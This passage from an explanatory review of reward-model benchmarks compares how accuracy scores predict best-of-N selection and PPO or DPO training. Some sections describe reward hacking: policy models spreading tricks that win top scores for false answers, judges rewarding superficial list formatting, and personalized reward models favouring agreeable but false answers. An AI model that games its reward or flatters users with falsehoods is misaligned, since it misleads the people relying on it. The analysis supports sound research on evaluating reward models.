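A user who votes for an answer that breaks a constraint may have seen the violation and not cared, since many constraints are easier to check by eye than facts are. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertive wording led crowdworkers to miss factual errors but had no significant effect on how often they reported formatting errors, which included ignoring a length requirement. Users can still miss a small overrun of a word limit.

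PPE offers indirect evidence of how much voters care about exact constraints. Its human preference set includes 4,583 prompts that Frick and colleagues class as instruction-following, and its correctness sets include the IFEval pairs, which test exact constraints. If these constraints often decided votes, the reward models that are best at spotting violations should also be good at predicting votes on instruction-following prompts.

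Across the nine scalar reward models and six judge results, accuracy on the IFEval pairs has almost no correlation (about 0.02) with accuracy at predicting people's votes. InternLM2-7B-Reward did best on the IFEval pairs but predicted only 61.4% of the votes. Claude 3.5 scored six points lower on those pairs but predicted 68.4% of the votes, more than any other single model.

The most likely explanation is that exact constraints rarely decide a vote. But the two answers in an Arena pair come from different models and can differ greatly in quality, while those in an IFEval pair come from the same model. This weakens the comparison, because voters might care about a constraint, but their votes would rarely show it if one answer is usually better for other reasons. Many Arena instructions are probably also looser than IFEval's.

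To measure this properly, researchers would have to show people an otherwise better answer that breaks a constraint next to a worse one that follows it, and ask which they would use. Frick and colleagues didn't do this, and Precise IF leaves such cases out.

The result would probably depend on why the user set the constraint. Someone filling in a form that cuts off text after 100 words can't use a 120-word answer, however good it is. Someone who asked for 100 words to avoid a long read might be happy with 120. A vote doesn't record the user's reason, and a verifier function marks the 120-word answer as a failure in both cases.

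### The case for each standard

Malik and colleagues chose correctness partly to avoid imposing disputed tastes. A benchmark based on votes makes the preferences of whoever happened to vote a target for everyone's reward models. A true statement is true for every user, so rewarding it doesn't favor one group's taste. For the same reason, they left subjective questions out of their Safety domain. Correctness labels also don't depend on what voters notice, although they can be wrong in other ways.

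But much of what people want from an answer, such as a suitable tone or amount of detail, can't be marked correct or incorrect. A reward model trained only on correctness would have no basis for choosing between two accurate answers, and the obvious way to learn what people like is from their choices.

A reward model can't predict pooled votes perfectly, because people want different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief answer to some question and 40% prefer a detailed one. A model that doesn't know who is asking can predict at most 60% of their votes on that pair. The highest accuracy on PPE's human preference set was 68.6%, from a group of language models judging together. Some of the votes they missed were probably careless or mistaken, but others must reflect real differences in taste, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

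### Preferences that belong to one person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from such differences. The test has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, taken from a dataset that includes each user's earlier questions and a list of points the user would want an answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash was given the list to write the chosen answer, and was instructed to avoid those points when writing the rejected one.

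In a hypothetical example, a user with an old knee injury asks how to start running. The chosen answer would adapt the plan to the injury, while the rejected one could be a sound plan for most beginners that never mentions knees.

Human annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote those they found unsatisfactory. In the three subject areas, the chosen answers averaged 4.94 to 4.99 for factual accuracy, and the rejected ones averaged 4.55 to 4.72. On the user's own list of points, the chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49.

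| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. Skywork's model, which scored highest overall in Malik and colleagues' results, chose the wrong answer for this user in about three cases out of ten. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personal preferences.

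That conclusion needs a qualification. The reward models in this comparison were given neither the user's history nor the list, so they had no information about the knee. Ma and colleagues left the history out because standard reward models haven't learned to use it and judged less accurately when they got it in raw form.

Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to an overlap between what these users wanted and what people want in general. The rejected answers were also slightly less helpful on average, which may have made them easier to identify. The results therefore mostly show how well general preferences predict an individual's, and are much weaker evidence of how well a reward model could serve a user if it were given information about that user.

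The labels record whether an answer covers the points on a list. Here too, the users never voted on which of the two answers they preferred. Using a list avoids some of the mistakes that voters make, but it assumes that the list captures what the user would have preferred.

Personalization could also make sycophancy worse. A reward model trained on one user's choices might learn that the user likes to be agreed with, and then score a false answer that agrees with the user above a true one that doesn't. Ma and colleagues' test can't detect this, because both answers in each pair are meant to be accurate. A test that could detect it would need pairs in which the answer that suits the user's taste is false and the other is true.

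## Do high scores lead to better answer selection and better training?

A reward model with a high benchmark score usually picks better answers, but it doesn't reliably train a better policy model. Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models for both tasks. The one that picked answers best was nearly useless for training, while another that scored 23 points lower on their benchmark trained the policy model well.

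### Picking one answer out of sixteen

The selection test covered 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks. Two sets cover mathematics, and one each covers coding, reasoning and general answer quality. The other two are IFEval, which tests exact constraints, and PopQA, which tests factual knowledge. Each reward model scored the answers, and the researchers graded the one it scored highest.

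The average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tasks. Factuality had the highest correlation of the six domains. Malik and colleagues attribute this to false statements spoiling answers to many kinds of question. Factuality scores also tend to rise with the size of the base model, so they may partly measure general ability.

The benchmark predicted results less well on PopQA and IFEval, the two tasks that test facts and constraints most directly. Results on these two also correlate less with results on the other five tasks, so they seem to depend on more specialized skills. The overall score is therefore likely to be less useful for predicting truthfulness or instruction-following than 0.87 suggests.

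Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak policy model. They also tried three stronger ones, but these produced so many correct answers that the reward model's choice hardly mattered. If 15 out of 16 answers are correct, a random pick is right 94% of the time, and a perfect reward model can add only six percentage points. If 8 out of 16 are correct, it can add 50. The correlation of 0.87 was measured where reward models had plenty of room to improve on a random pick, and it could be lower for stronger policy models.

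### Picking the most obedient of eight answers

*IF-RewardBench* tested answer selection on instruction-following alone. For each of 300 new instructions from a chat platform, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers, and people labeled which constraints each answer met. Fifteen judges then picked the best of the eight, and the paper measured the share of constraints that the chosen answers met.

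The table shows eight of the judges, with their Precise IF scores and their Kendall correlations for ranking whole answers on *IF-RewardBench*.

| Judge | Precise IF | *IF-RewardBench* | Constraints met by the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 71.3 | 0.456 | 85.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.4 | 0.513 | 85.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 51.3 | 0.270 | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1 | 0.288 | 83.5% |
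| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 0.133 | 81.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29.4 | 0.041 | 81.5% |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 0.124 | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 0.000 | 79.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked answers no better than chance on *IF-RewardBench*, so its 79.6% is probably close to what random selection would achieve. If so, the best judge reduced the share of broken constraints from about 20% to 14%, a useful gain that still leaves more than two thirds of the violations.

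A benchmark is useful here if the judge that scores higher on it also picks better answers. According to the published scores, of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 judges, this holds for 96 with *IF-RewardBench*, 85 with LLMBar's misleading items, 84 with Precise IF and 83 with the IFBench that tests judges. Guessing would get about half right.

Precise IF therefore helps predict how well a judge selects answers that follow instructions, but it can be misleading for particular models. Skywork's reward model had the fourth-highest Precise IF score of the 15 judges but came eighth at selection, barely ahead of a small Qwen model that scored 35 points lower on Precise IF. This is possibly because Precise IF leaves out constraints that no program can check. *IF-RewardBench* also had an advantage in this comparison, because the same team used the same labeling and judging procedures for the benchmark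 and the selection test.

### Seventeen training runs

For the training test, Malik and colleagues again started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained it with PPO, once for each of 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tulu preference data. They then averaged each trained policy model's scores on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

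The table shows seven of the runs. The best-of-16 column is the average result when the same reward model only picks answers.

| Base of the reward model | Its training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
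| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based reward model in the top row scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2, the highest of the 17, and picked the best answers. Training with it raised the policy model's score by only 0.4 points, from 54.1 to 54.5. The Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 picked much worse answers, but training with it raised the policy model's score by 6.1 points, to 60.2.

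Nine of the 17 reward models share Tulu's lineage and were trained on preference data that matches the PPO prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policy models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, higher-scoring reward models did not produce visibly better policy models. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models, the three trained on flipped preferences, whose policy models scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

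Those three also have a large effect on the correlations. These figures are calculated from the published results:

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The 14 with unflipped preferences | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The nine that match the policy model | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The −0.72 correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results depends on five reward models that don't match the policy model. All five have high scores but did poorly in training. Without them, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance, so the −0.72 isn't evidence that scoring well makes a reward model worse for training.

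### Shared lineage and matching prompts

Malik and colleagues blame the failed runs on two kinds of mismatch. Three reward models were built on a different base model from the policy model, and two were trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

Their results allow a rough estimate of each effect. The Llama-based reward model trained only on Tulu data led to a score of 56.4. Two Tulu-based reward models with the same data and training settings led to 59.5 and 60.3, so using the Llama base lowered the score by three or four points. The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's data led to 57.0 and 58.5, a smaller drop.

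Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B are closely related, since both are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. So a reward model can apparently fail when used to train even a close relative of the model it was built from. The gap remained when the team reran PPO with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

But Malik and colleagues used only one policy model. If a mismatch causes the failures, the Llama-based reward models should do better than the Tulu-based ones at training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They did not test this, so the Llama-based reward models might instead have a flaw that PPO would exploit when training any policy model.

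The team also found that reward models tend to favor answers from their own base model. The researchers had their reward models rank eight language models' answers to each of 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the other two families showed the same pattern. The effect was small but statistically significant. It persisted among reward models trained on the same data, although training on Tulu's preference data also raised the rank of Tulu's answers.

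This preference can't fully explain the failed runs. During PPO, all the answers come from one policy model, Tulu, and giving them all the same bonus doesn't change which ones PPO favors. The preference would matter if some of Tulu's answers sounded more like Llama than others. A Llama-based reward model would then reward Tulu for imitating Llama's style, which might not improve the content. The PPO results don't show whether this happened.

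For developers who plan to use PPO, Malik and colleagues suggest copying the training recipe of the highest-scoring reward model and applying it to a base model that matches the policy model. They advise against downloading the highest-scoring model itself.

### When the scores are too close together

A reward model can also rank answers perfectly, yet training with it can still be slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. Methods like PPO make an answer more probable when its reward is above the average for that prompt, and the change grows with the distance from the average. If all the likely answers have almost the same score, their probabilities change little.

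Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance. For one prompt and one policy model,

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

where both averages run over the answers that the policy model would give, weighted by how likely it is to give them.

Suppose a policy model gives two answers to a question about cricket equally often, one true and one with a subtle error. Reward model A scores them 0.51 and 0.49, while reward model B scores them 0.70 and 0.30. Both rank the true answer first, so their accuracy is the same. But the variance of B's scores is 0.2² = 0.04, which is 400 times the variance of A's, 0.01² = 0.0001.

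Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

The result holds for both the true quality of the answers and the reward model's own score. In the example, the lower limit on training time is about 7.4 times (the cube root of 400) as high for A as for B. This is only a lower limit, so B could still be slow for other reasons.

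Multiplying all of A's scores by 20 would give them the same variance as B's, so researchers normalize scores before comparing variance to remove the effect of scale. If a reward model still has low variance after normalization, most of its score range covers differences that rarely arise in this policy model's answers. For example, it might score sensible answers far above gibberish but true answers barely above subtly false ones.

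The researchers then prove that for any starting policy model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and a very inaccurate one that trains it faster. If there are 100 possible answers, the inaccurate model may rank as few as 2% of the pairs correctly, which is the share of pairs that include any one particular answer. A reward model could reach 2% by scoring a single excellent answer far above the rest and ranking the other 99 in reverse order, and a policy model could learn that one answer quickly.

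The proof uses a simplified policy model that has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and it assumes exact calculations, whereas real training relies on samples. Razin and colleagues report that their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some cases, a policy model learned better from an imperfect reward model than from the true reward, because the imperfect one had a higher variance.

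This helps explain why selection and training can give different results. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring answer whatever the margin, so a score of 0.51 beats 0.49 just as surely as 0.70 beats 0.30. Variance also depends on the policy model, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's typical answers but similar scores to another's. Low variance could therefore explain the failures of Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models, although they didn't publish the variances that would confirm it.

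### Training finds flaws that selection misses

Low variance slows training, but some reward models make the policy model worse. They give high scores to certain bad answers, and training makes those answers more common.

Suppose 1 in 100 of a policy model's answers contains a trick that gives a false answer the top score. In best-of-16 sampling, at least one of the 16 answers will contain the trick about 15% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15. The user then gets a false answer, but the policy model is no more likely to use the trick on the next prompt. In PPO, each success makes the trick more likely, and it can eventually appear in most answers. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this but doesn't remove the incentive.

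Selection can also show early signs of the problem. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick the best of K answers and plotted the share of correct picks as K rose from 1 to 32. More answers increase the chance that at least one is correct, so a perfect reward model's curve never falls. But they also increase the chance that a wrong answer gets a high score because of a flaw in the reward model. On coding problems, many reward models' curves peaked and then declined. Testing a reward model only at its peak can therefore miss a flaw that is visible at K = 32.

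The PPO results from Malik and colleagues probably understate this problem, because they report the best checkpoint (a copy of the policy model saved during training) for each reward model. If a policy model improved and then deteriorated, the results show it at its best.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested reward models in training by asking people to compare the resulting policy models. They used each of nine leading reward models from 2024 to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original Llama model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena users. The answer each reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a random place in its ranking. The researchers trained the copies on these pairs with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena for six days, where users cast 12,190 votes.

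The table gives the resulting ratings and two of the reward models' accuracies on PPE. The ratings have a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model used for training | MMLU-Pro pairs | IFEval pairs | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 62% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 68% | 57% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 64% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 62% | 1200 |
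| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66% | 58% | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 54% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68% | 62% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 63% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that users could detect. The best added 38 points, which on the usual scale means winning about 55% of votes against the original model. Larger reward models were not always better, since the one with 340 billion parameters came last.

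The best predictor of the ratings was a reward model's accuracy at predicting human votes, which makes sense because the ratings also come from votes. Among the correctness tests, mathematics was the best predictor, with a published correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.49 for MMLU-Pro, 0.16 for the IFEval pairs and 0.15 for the GPQA science questions. With nine reward models, a correlation below about 0.67 could easily be due to chance, so the results for knowledge and constraints are weak evidence of how well those tests predict the ratings.

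Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on that benchmark, which left little difference in quality for it to detect.

A reward model's weaker categories seem to matter more than its average. The researchers compared how accurately reward models predicted votes in several categories of prompt, such as coding and instruction-following. The correlation with the ratings reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model mostly by its weaker categories. They suggest that the policy model can exploit a weakness in any area during training. So a reward model with a good overall score but a low score on constraints could be risky.

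These results also complicate the explanation based on lineage. InternLM2-7B-Reward trained the Llama policy model well even though it isn't from the Llama family, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is, made no difference. A lineage mismatch may matter less in DPO, where the policy model learns from a fixed set of its own early answers and can't keep finding new ways to raise its score.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

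A generative judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason, which *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls spurious correctness. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One response is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list, while the other is cold. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response but gives the list as its reason. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, yet a policy model trained by this judge could learn to add lists without responding more sympathetically.

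The researchers compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that were almost equally accurate on RewardBench 2, at 88.5% and 87.9%. (They split its items into pairs, so these scores are higher than best-of-4 scores would be.) They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

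To find out why, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and check whether the judge's own explanation covered the same main points. RRM-32B's reasons failed this check in 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers combined both results in a fidelity score:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons)

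This gives 56.0% for RRM-32B and 70.2% for Qwen3-14B, a clear difference between two judges that looked equal.

Across all the judges Lai and colleagues used for training, the policy model's average result had a correlation of 0.38 with accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 with fidelity. Much of this gap comes from the failed run. Across the six other runs for which they give full results, the correlations are 0.66 for accuracy and 0.81 for fidelity. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

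Model family could also have affected the result. Qwen3-14B and the judges in the six other runs all belong to the same family as the policy model. The fidelity scores also depend on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and did the checking. When the researchers tested Gemini-3-Pro as a judge, it had by far the lowest rate of spurious correctness, at 1.7%, probably in part because it agreed with its own reasoning. A judge's written explanation also may not describe what led to its verdict.

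Lai and colleagues provide better evidence by training two copies of Qwen3-14B as judges with different rewards. The first earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the second only when its reasons also matched the reference. Requiring matching reasons cut the rate of spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 from 29.0% to 14.6%. The policy model trained with the second judge averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the one trained with the first. But the requirement also raised the accuracy of the judge's verdicts from 88.1% to 92.0%, so better reasons may not explain all of the policy model's improvement.

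### Does either score predict truthfulness or obedience after training?

None of these experiments tests separately whether a reward model's Factuality or Precise IF score predicts how truthful a policy model becomes or how well it follows instructions. Malik and colleagues report PPO results only as an average over nine tasks, and Frick and colleagues measured votes rather than either quality directly.

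Even the policy models' average score shows no sign of rising with the reward models' Factuality and Precise IF scores. Some reward models in the PPO test can be matched by their training settings to a separate table of domain scores. (The table's column headings are out of order, but its values match those in the main results.) One of these reward models scored 57.3 on Factuality and 31.2 on Precise IF, and its policy model averaged 60.2. Another scored 70.9 and 41.2, and its policy model averaged 60.1.

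Lai and colleagues did test obedience after training, using the IFBench that Pyatkin and colleagues designed for policy models:

| Judge used for training | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | IFBench after training | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-8B) | | 32.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 35.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 30.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 26.9 | 59.7 |
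| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 29.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 31.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 31.6 | 61.7 |

All six judges raised the average, mostly through large gains in general conversation, but only one raised the IFBench score, and it was the least accurate of the six on RewardBench 2. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Still, these results are no reason to expect a policy model to follow exact constraints better because its judge has a high overall score. The RewardBench 2 accuracy figures also combine several domains, so they can't show what accuracy on Precise IF alone would have predicted.

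The suite has no test specifically for truthfulness. The closest is GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. The original model scored 60.9, and all six trained versions scored lower, between 57.1 and 60.3.

The most encouraging result is still from Peng and colleagues. Their policy model scored higher on tests of both facts and constraints when RewardAgent, rather than an ordinary reward model, chose its training answers. But the experiment compared two whole systems, so it can't show how much a given rise in a reward model's score on either benchmark would improve the trained model.

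Some developers avoid relying on a reward model for exact constraints. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a set of small models in separate stages. RLHF came first, to improve overall answer quality, and the team reports that it also made answers less wordy and improved reasoning. The next stage covered only strict instruction-following and used verifiable rewards. Stages for mathematics, coding and software engineering followed.

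Across all these stages, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 70.8 to 90.2, and its score on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench rose from 21.2 to 40.8. These totals don't show how much of the gain came from the instruction-following stage. But when a program supplies the reward for obeying a constraint, a reward model's poor Precise IF score does much less harm.
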